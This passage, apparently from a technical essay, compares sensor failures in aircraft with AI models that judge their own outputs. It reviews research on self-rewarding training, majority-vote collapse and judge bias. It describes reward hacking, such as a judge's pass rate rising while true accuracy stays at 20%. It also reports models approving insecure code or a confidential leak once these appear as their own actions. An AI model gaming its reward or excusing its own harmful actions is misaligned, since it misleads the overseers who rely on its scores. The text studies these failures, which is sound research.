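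A bias that appears suddenly is also easier to find than one that was always there. If the thermometer's reading jumps by 2 degrees in a minute, either the sensor has changed or the room is warming at a rate of 120 degrees per hour, which is implausible in a living room. If the thermometer drifts by 2 degrees over a year, a slight change in the weather or the insulation would explain the readings equally well.

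### Two sensors, three sensors

The usual remedy is to add sensors. With a second thermometer, the controller can detect a fault when the two readings disagree, but it cannot tell which thermometer is faulty. With a third, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably faulty, provided those two have not failed in the same way.

Redundant sensors can protect a controller much less when their failures are not independent. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 flights in 100 million. Now suppose that a single event, such as a careless wash, disables two sensors at once on one flight in a million. It will cause more than 30 times as many double failures as coincidence does. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and adding identical sensors does little to prevent it. Panels of AI judges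 with correlated errors have the same weakness.

*A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) describes several shared causes of sensor failure in aviation. Ice can block several probes at once, lightning can melt them, damage to the aircraft's nose can disturb the air around them, and ground crews can forget to remove their covers. If the faulty sensors give similar readings, majority voting may reject the sensor that works.

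The flight-control computers on the Airbus A321 compare each of three sensors with the average of all three and reject any that differs by more than a set amount, according to a report by BFU (2015), the German air accident investigation bureau. If the same rule were applied to three thermometers reading 22, 22 and 20 in a room at 20 °C, the average would be 21.3. The two biased thermometers would be 0.7 degrees from the average and the accurate one 1.3 degrees from it. With a limit of 1 degree, the rule would reject the accurate thermometer and keep the two biased ones.

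### The loss of XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand. *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before it was returned.

The fault involved the sensors that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The A320's computers normally prevent that by limiting the angle, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

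According to the BEA's findings, excerpted in Albright (2016), workers rinsed the fuselage three days before the flight without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got inside two of the three. The water froze during the cruise, and the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal readings for that stage of the flight. The monitoring system gave no warning because they had stuck at nearly the same time and angle. The third sensor was working when the crew later needed it.

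On the way back to Perpignan, the crew decided to test the stall protection. Airbus's manual called for this test at about 14,000 feet, but they started it at about 4,000. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the computers to intervene. The true angle of attack rose while the two frozen sensors kept giving the cruise value, so the protection never activated. The computers also used the frozen values to calculate the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays, so these speeds were too low.

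A stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The signal came from the third sensor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to its full nose-up position, and nobody moved it back. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

The ice was one of several causes. The BEA also criticised the improvised test, and the pilots had no specific training for such flights. Their test of the protection system did expose the fault, but they carried it out too low to recover. The written programme listed minimum speeds that were based on the aircraft's weight and did not depend on the frozen sensors. If the crew had read these out beforehand, they would have known the speed at which to stop the test.

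The aircraft already had another way to check the angle-of-attack sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. After the sensors froze, the two estimates disagreed, and a cockpit screen displayed a message to check the weight, which the crew did not notice. The frozen readings matched each other, so comparing the sensors did not reveal the fault. Comparing the readings with a model of the aircraft did, because they contradicted other data on board. The fault was therefore not the kind of consistent error that defeats every internal check.

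In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on an A321 that had taken off from Bilbao. The maximum permitted angle of attack falls as an aircraft flies faster, and once the limit fell below the frozen reading, the computers pushed the nose down as if a stall were near. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick, and the crew then had to keep pulling to stay level. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, found that the computers had rejected the third sensor because it disagreed with the two frozen ones.

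A fault message also pointed to the third sensor. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. After reviewing the values from all three sensors, the technicians suggested that the two that agreed might be the frozen ones. The crew switched off one of those units, which disabled the stall protection, and they no longer had to hold the stick back. They landed safely. A later safety directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AD 2015-0087* (2015), dealt with replacing the sensors.

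Researchers have since proposed many *virtual sensors*, which estimate a quantity from other measurements and a model, as the weight calculation did. Lopes and colleagues reviewed more than 40 papers on detecting faults in air data sensors, and about 80% of the methods used a virtual sensor. These methods can fail too, because turbulence and uncertain aerodynamics make the models inaccurate, and a detector that relies too heavily on its model will raise false alarms.

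*Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026), an Airbus document written for EASA, sets out tests to catch such false alarms. The tests include stalls, long steady flights and a wind that reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds. Goupil writes that certified monitoring still relies mainly on consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection. The project is looking for ways to detect probes that fail together and give readings that agree.

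### Inertial navigation and the need for fixes

The thermostat's error stays at 2 degrees because the room loses heat. In a system that only adds up its measurements, a constant bias makes the error keep growing. An inertial navigation system, for example, measures acceleration, adds it up over time to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position. It needs no signal from outside the vehicle.

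If a train on a straight, level track calculates its position from an accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, its position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.001 × t² metres. That is 180 metres after ten minutes and about 6.5 kilometres after an hour. The accelerometer readings alone cannot reveal this error, because they do not depend on where the train is.

A *position fix*, such as a satellite reading or a station at a known point on the track, can reveal the bias. If the train started from rest at a known place and a fix after ten minutes shows that the calculated position is 180 metres off, the bias must be 2 × 180/600², or 0.001 m/s². The fix doesn't have to be very precise, since a 10-metre error would change the estimated bias by only about 6%. If fixes corrected both position and speed every five minutes, the position error would stay below about 45 metres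 even if the bias itself were not corrected.

Navigation systems can therefore combine a smooth internal estimate with occasional outside measurements that are rougher but do not drift. The internal estimate is useful between these measurements but deteriorates without them. Lopes and colleagues note that integrating inertial and satellite measurements over time often produces errors too large for reliable diagnosis of air data sensors.

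### How far the comparison with AI training goes

In reinforcement learning, the reward corresponds to the thermometer reading. If the judge is biased towards long answers, more effective training will make the answers longer, just as a higher gain transfers more of the thermometer's bias to the room's temperature.

A second reference, like the model of the room, is harder to find for a language model. An engineer can write an equation for how a room loses heat, but nobody has one for what makes advice good. But a language model can answer thousands of related questions, while a thermometer gives one number at a time. Some of the language model's mistakes will contradict its other answers, which provides more evidence for internal checks.

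The thermostat also has a setpoint. It stops adjusting the temperature once the reading reaches 20, so a 2-degree bias leaves the room 2 degrees off. Reinforcement learning usually has no such stopping point and keeps favouring whatever scores higher, including answers where the judge's error is largest. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" could ruin a model's accuracy in this way.

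A thermostat differs most clearly from a self-judging model in that its thermometer does not learn. The thermometer's bias stays the same whatever the thermostat does to the heater. When a model judges its own answers, the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores, so training on the answers can change the judging too. A thermostat with this problem could bring the reading to 20 either by heating the room or by altering the thermometer. A rising score might mean better answers or a more lenient judge, and the score alone does not show which.

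## Models that grade their own answers

Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences and then freeze it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that would improve along with the model it judged. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they repeatedly had Meta's language model Llama 2 70B score its own answers and trained it on the results.

### The self-rewarding method

Before the loop began, the model trained on 3,200 human-written examples of how to answer a request and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round then had five steps:

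1. A model writes new prompts, using human-written ones as examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, using a judging prompt that covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. If the scores are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
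5. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, through a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The updated model starts the next round.

In the main experiments a separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, although the model in training could do that too.

Yuan and colleagues measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before any self-judged training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs also rose over the two rounds, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-based grading examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before the loop started.

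However, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds, and the win rate on mathematics and logic prompts barely changed. Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. The data processing inequality would also lead us to expect this.

Several parts of the experiment came from outside the self-grading loop. People wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept a grading example only if its scores matched a human ranking. Another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each training run, and GPT-4 judged the benchmark. GPT-4 did not share the model's random errors, but it may have shared its preference for long answers. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the results.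 In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, they also preferred the later models. That supports the benchmark result, though people can favour long answers too.

### Why the gains level off

According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), self-rewarding soon stalls because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. The paper adds a *meta-judge* role, in which the same model compares two of its own judgments of an answer to pick the more accurate one. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding in the same set-up reached 34.9% after three rounds and only 35.5% after four.

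The way the method picks its judging examples limits what the meta-judge can correct. The judge scores each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method then selects the answer whose scores vary most, which targets noise. If the judge overrates an answer by the same amount every time, the scores hardly vary, so the method is likely to pass over it.

Length bias needed a separate remedy, which the researchers supplied themselves. They knew from earlier work that judges favour long answers, so they added a rule that picks the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the chosen one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. They also found that the meta-judge preferred long judgments, and had to filter those too.

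Another reason for the plateau is that the chosen and rejected answers become alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama3.1-8B through four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers in each pair. The gap between them shrank by a factor of nine. DPO changes the model in proportion to

∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected),

where π is the probability the model gives an answer and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two directions nearly cancel and the model stops learning. A coarse scale makes this worse. *IPO* (2025) found that self-rewarding judges with a five-point scale often gave the better and the worse answer the same score.

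The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is to take rejected answers from the original model when they score lower than the current model's own, and chosen answers from a briefly trained successor when they score higher. Two rounds of this gave a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four ordinary rounds. But the current model still judges which answer is better, and a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers strengthens the training signal without making those judgments more accurate.

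A theoretical result has the same limit. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and an update fails if the model ends up giving its own most likely answer a probability of a half or less. A model that gives 99% to a wrong answer therefore counts as a success. The theorem explains how such a loop becomes stable and confident, but it doesn't show that the loop becomes right. (Majority-vote rewards raise the same problem.)

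### Higher scores from the same judge

*RLSR* (2025) argues that a model can learn from its own judgments without outside verification because checking a solution is easier than producing one. The paper acknowledges that *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well, remains a challenge.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested such a loop on GSM8K, where the right answers are known. Qwen3 models trained against their own judgments, in a setting that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Training made the wrong answers more convincing to other models as well, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them. Zhou also shows that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, which was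 80% here. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the gap could be at most 5 percentage points.

According to Zhou, a judge shown a proposed answer rates how plausible it is. A "de-anchored" reward, designed to remove the proposed answer's influence, kept false acceptances at zero throughout training. The way the judge was asked had therefore hidden some errors that a better-designed loop could detect.

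The format of a judgment mattered just as much in *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge to decide whether answers met a list of criteria. An identical copy of the judge audited its reasoning and supplied the reward. When both copies replied with YES or NO, training made YES more common, and the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy stayed at 73%. When the auditing copy gave a score from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%, but the reward rose by about as much as before, so the reward alone would not have distinguished the run that improved accuracy from the one that didn't.

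The improved loop still went wrong when it ran too long. In the main run, with a model of 9 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues tracked several tests whose answers never entered the reward:

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
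| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

By step 130, the loop had improved the judge on every test in the table without using correct answers in the reward, which is strong evidence that self-judging can help. But Liu and colleagues needed human labels to know when to stop, and chose step 130 with the help of 100 prompts that people had checked.

### A judge whose criteria drift

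A judge can also become too severe. This happened when Li and colleagues trained one on its own verdicts about a fixed set of responses. The judge was not given a correct list of each user's criteria, such as whether a reply should be concise. They describe the experiment in a single paragraph, so it shows that drift can happen but not how often. Rescoring old responses after every round would reveal such drift, but a falling acceptance rate could also mean that a lenient judge had improved.

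Li and colleagues conclude that the judge should stay fixed. This keeps the judge from drifting but also from learning, and the results in *RecurSE* complicate the advice. When Liu and colleagues froze the auditing copy, accuracy on the hard criteria peaked at 62.7%, compared with 73.7% at the chosen checkpoint when both copies changed together.

*CREAM* (2024) argues that treating every self-made label as true leads to overconfident mistakes. It proposes distrusting these labels when several reward models rank a pair of answers differently. This filters out unstable preferences but keeps any that all the reward models share.

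### Judging one's own work

The errors described so far can affect a judge's rating of anyone's answers, but judges also treat their own output differently. A model shows *self-preference* when it rates its own text above text by others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found self-preference in leading models of the time, and all three models it tested could pick out their own writing more often than chance. The researchers then used further training to change how well a model recognised its own text, and found that the better it recognised that text, the more strongly it preferred it.

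Models may favor their own answers because the text is familiar, rather than because they recognize it as theirs. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examined *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Compared with human raters, models gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, whether or not the models had written it. A model's own text tends to be the least unexpected to it, so a preference for familiar text would look like a preference for its own. If this explanation is right, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, and a second model may share it if the same phrasing is familiar to that model.

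Part of the measured preference may also be deserved. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its answers against a much weaker model's could correctly prefer its own every time, yet early studies would have counted this as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias. According to a summary in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), that study found that most of the harm from self-preference occurs when the model's own answer is wrong.

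Khullar and colleagues studied a different effect by keeping the judged work the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. They had models write code patches for real software problems and then rate whether the patches were correct. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a new conversation, as something a user had supplied. In the other conditions, it rated the patch right after writing it, either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question.

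The model rated code patches that had been tested to see whether they worked. In a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question and 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, mainly because it rated broken patches higher. In another setting, hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code when the patch appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

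Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. The ratings shifted because the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and they shifted most when the model really had written it. On another model's code, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones 99% of the time in every format, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by others can miss the problem. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The tasks were short and simple, though, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the effect would be in long, realistic ones.

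A closed loop can expose this bias, because the same model gives contradictory ratings when asked about the same action in both ways. The contradiction doesn't show which rating is right, but the software tests did in this case. Starting a new conversation easily avoids the bias. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a model on its own judgments of how well it follows written principles. It makes a separate call for each judgment and leaves out the reasoning behind the answer. This removes the cue from the conversation, but the text is as familiar to the model as before.

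### A test that found almost no favouritism

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 24 models, including itself and two other Claude models, on 904 scenarios that tested honesty, safety and similar behaviour. They report negligible bias favouring Claude models. On 50 scenarios that people also rated, the correlation between Claude's scores and the human ratings was 0.84.

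Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found the opposite in a smaller study. Four models answered medical questions with half of the user's last message missing, and four judges, one from each model's provider, decided whether the answers showed enough caution. Judges favoured models from their own provider, even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was in general (p = 0.04). This was the lowest p-value the test could give (1/24), because it compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. However, the result rests on only four judges.

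The difference most likely comes from the criteria the judges applied. Petrova and Burden wrote specific pass and fail criteria for each scenario, which leaves less room for taste, whereas Afrasyab's judges applied one general criterion about appropriate uncertainty. Criteria can't be the whole explanation, because Afrasyab cites a study by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted when the criteria were objective. Claude's judge also read finished transcripts, mostly by other models, so the cue that Khullar and colleagues identified was probably absent.

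A judge without in-group bias can still make the same error about every model. In-group bias is a difference between how a judge treats related models and how it treats others, so measuring it does not reveal an error that affects both equally. Afrasyab's data show such an error. On 50 answers, the four judges found enough caution in 66% to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians found it in 52%. Petrova and Burden's judge often gave the same score as the human raters but cited different failures as the reason.

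### Problems the judge could not have fixed

If a model judges answers with the same knowledge it uses to write them, it should judge worst on the questions it answers worst. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in good answers. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback about the error.

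The researchers picked cases in which Qwen3-8B had repaired the answer with feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini-3-Flash which of the two revisions was better. The repaired one was always the correct choice. Gemini chose it 87.7% of the time on queries where Gemini could repair the answer without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time on queries where Gemini had also needed feedback.

The drop of 15.5 points fits the idea that answering and judging fail together, though some of it may reflect harder queries, which any judge would find difficult. Gemini still recognised a repair on 72.2% of the queries that it could not repair alone, which is the advantage that *RLSR* relies on.

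Results were worse in real conversations. When only the revision made with feedback dealt with the user's complaint, a stronger judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, preferred it in just 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. These figures are less certain because another model labelled whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with human labels on real conversations. If the figures are even roughly right, a developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that user feedback makes answers worse and discard the feedback that corrects the judge.

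### Revising without feedback

A model can also use its own judgment to revise an answer without further training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), the best-known statement of the sceptical view, reported that models could not reliably find and fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) found that models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters struggled to correct their answers even with help. After a wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote itself a hint that did not reveal it. It then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails even after seeing the correct answer is unlikely to succeed without it. However, the test also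 requires the model to write a useful hint, which is a different skill from noticing a mistake.

Larger models do much better on some errors. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted errors when asked only to improve the answer, while Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7%. With feedback, the figures rose to 95.6% and 77.9%. But someone had inserted these errors into another model's answer, and the model revising it had no particular reason to make the same errors. *Self-Correction Bench* found that models have a blind spot for their own errors, so success with planted errors probably overstates how well a model can repair its own.

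## Models rewarded for agreement or confidence

A model can also train on its own answers without grading them. With a majority-vote reward, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the model's most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. This requires no answer key or judging prompt, but a program must be able to compare the answers. Most experiments therefore use maths problems that end in a number or a short expression.

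A *certainty reward* can be calculated from a single answer. It is based on the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens as it wrote, and it is higher when the model puts most of the probability on a few of them.

Both rewards assume that a model's preferred answers tend to be right. Often they are, and the gains can be large. In *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training on test questions without their answers raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points across 42 model-benchmark pairs. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could also earn the majority-vote reward without doing any maths, by answering "0" to every problem.

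### How a vote becomes a certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what one round of this training does to a single question. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the majority answer has probability p before the round, the best possible update gives it

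p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The update multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the other weights alone, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose β = 1, so the multiplier is about 2.72. The model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and assorted other answers 25% of the time. After one round the wrong answer has 1.09/(1.09 + 0.6), or 64%. If the updated model becomes the reference for the next round, the process continues like this:

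| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it climbs from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the majority answer had been correct, the reward would have climbed in the same way and accuracy would have reached 93%. A developer who sees only the votes and the reward can't tell the two cases apart.

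The table's figures apply only if the reference is reset every round. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference, repeating the exact update gives the same distribution as the first round, so the wrong answer would stay at 64%. The right answer would still be less likely than before training, but more training would not lower its probability further. In practice the penalty for moving away from the reference is often weak or absent. He and colleagues left it out of their default settings, and when they added one with β = 0.005, it delayed the decline by only about 40 steps. At that value the multiplier is e^200, so even a fixed reference would hardly limit the majority answer's probability.

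*Sharpening* is training that makes a model more certain of what it already preferred, right or wrong. He and colleagues prove that majority-vote training drives the probability of the majority answer toward 1 and the probability of every other answer toward 0. The proof assumes that the same answer wins the vote in every round and that every update makes more than negligible progress. If each update reaches its optimum, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 in the example. The result holds whether or not the majority answer is correct.

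To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four maths problems with 1,024 answers per vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the votes. Fifty steps later they had 98.5% to 99.8%, and the leading answer to each problem never changed.

The leader is less secure with fewer votes. In a sample of eight, the 35% answer from the example would beat the 40% answer a little over a third of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of luck in the first few votes can permanently settle which answer wins. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, the runner-up has an even chance of winning if it starts level with the leader, and its chance falls off like the tail of a bell curve as the initial gap grows. In a real network, the votes also affect the leaders indirectly, because lowering the probability of a trailing answer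 can lower one leader's probability more than the other's.

Hwang and colleagues used this theory to forecast, before training, which answers three models would settle on in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. If a developer can afford a few true labels, they seem well used early in training, on questions where the leading answers are still close.

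### Early gains and later collapse

A theorem about one question doesn't cover training on thousands. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on about 17,000 maths problems. One run used an answer key, and another used the majority answer out of eight. They tested both resulting models on problems from three maths competitions.

At first the vote worked as well as the answer key, and sometimes better. Then the reward and the accuracy separated. The model agreed with itself more and more, while its scores on the competition problems fell. (This collapse takes place within one training run, unlike the model collapse that comes from training on generated text over several generations.)

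He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing the randomness of the answers, the batch size, the penalty and the number of votes, but nearly every setting still ended in decline. The model collapsed sooner with more votes. With 32 answers per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while with eight it lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, so training also reinforces that answer faster. When they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

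Certainty rewards fail in ways that depend on the formula. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, so the model learns to write very short answers. Two others average the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model learns to lower the average by repeating itself. A fourth, self-certainty, rewards the model for spreading probability very unevenly over the possible next tokens. In these experiments, models trained with it declined about as slowly as those trained with majority voting.

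Self-certainty did worse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on Qwen and Llama models and found that performance collapsed in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra pretraining in mathematics. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Llama models benefited only after the researchers trained them on examples with written-out reasoning.

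These results look much worse than the 20-point average in *CoRE*. This may be partly because *CoRE* adapted models to the test questions, while Rahman and colleagues trained for a long time on 1,024 separate problems. The number of problems matters a great deal.

He et al. found that models that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from training with an answer key. They recommend short, aggressive runs as a low-compute way to choose a model, and say that this needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but measuring when a model collapses does require correct answers, because they define collapse as the point where the vote-based rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time.

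### What happens on single problems

He and colleagues also trained the same model with a certainty reward on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the answer with the highest reward was usually right from early on, even though the model's most likely response was wrong. So the reward brought out something the model could already do, which is as much as the data processing inequality allows.

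A follow-up experiment fits less well with the idea that each problem sharpens independently. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model became more confident in its mistakes, but its answers to two other problems, which it had not trained on, changed from wrong to right. The test was favourable because the same two problems had improved in the first experiment. Still, something useful carried over from training on mostly wrong answers.

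On the Countdown puzzle, He et al. found that rewarding models for solutions they judged correct gave much higher accuracy than rewarding them for certainty. A Countdown player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The researchers had two Qwen models generate solutions, then judge each one in response to a separate prompt. Around step 200 of training on these judgments, the judgments became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

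He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model. But the model applied those rules itself, so the loop was still closed by the definition used here. It worked because the model's mistakes in searching for a solution mostly didn't recur when it checked one. The quality of the checking also depended on the model, which would not be true with a compiler or a proof checker. The smaller base model succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

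### Why a larger training set can collapse

He and colleagues found that training on majority votes became less stable with more data, although more data usually makes a model more reliable. They trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model wasn't ruined even when they used 32 problems chosen because the majority was wrong on almost all of them, and its scores on two of the competitions rose. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else.

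*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this in more detail. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect one problem. Others push the answers to all problems in the same direction, such as toward shorter answers or a particular number. In a set of 1,000 problems, a parameter that matters for only one of them receives a thousandth of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives some from every problem.

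Training makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours for each problem, but this happens more slowly as the set grows, because the model trains on each problem less often. Meanwhile, any small preference shared across the problems grows at a speed that doesn't depend on how many there are. The problems keep their different answers if those settle before the shared preference grows large enough to override them. Otherwise, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

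Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers and three votes. If the model gives one answer with probability p, the average push from the vote is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at an even split and zero at certainty, and it peaks at F* = 0.096, when p is about 79%. Below this point a problem amplifies a shared push, and above it the problem resists. The critical number of problems is roughly

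N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and F(a) is the push at the model's initial confidence, a. If the model starts by favouring one answer 62% to 38%, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. Ding's simulations put the numerator at about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the formula therefore gives 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or about 510 problems. Simulating this case directly gave 536. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to about a quarter.

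In simulated runs above the critical number, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing. The critical number of 536 is close to He and colleagues' 512 problems only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ for the simulation. Other settings gave critical numbers from 60 to 8,740.

To test the mechanism, Ding trained a small network to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves always reversed the network's answer, so no parameter could push every problem towards the same answer, and no run collapsed. When Ding put a shared parameter back in, the collapses returned, and when that parameter was strong enough, nearly every run collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure, but weaker evidence about large language models, which Ding did not test.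 Measurements taken before training also underestimated the danger. In one condition that was safe according to the theory, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also derives that majority votes and shared parameters cause a model to drift towards one answer. It proposes preventing the vote from directly changing the final answer's tokens, so that training acts only on the reasoning before them.

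Ding tried a different remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The network no longer gave the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums. Without an answer key, a balanced set of arbitrary answers is much harder to recognise as a failure than a "0" for every problem, which is obviously wrong.

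### When wrong votes point the right way

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) makes the best case for majority-vote training. It starts from the original experiments on this method, in which the most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of a set of maths problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. Sharpening alone does not explain this increase, because strengthening the existing majority on each problem could not make the majority right more often.

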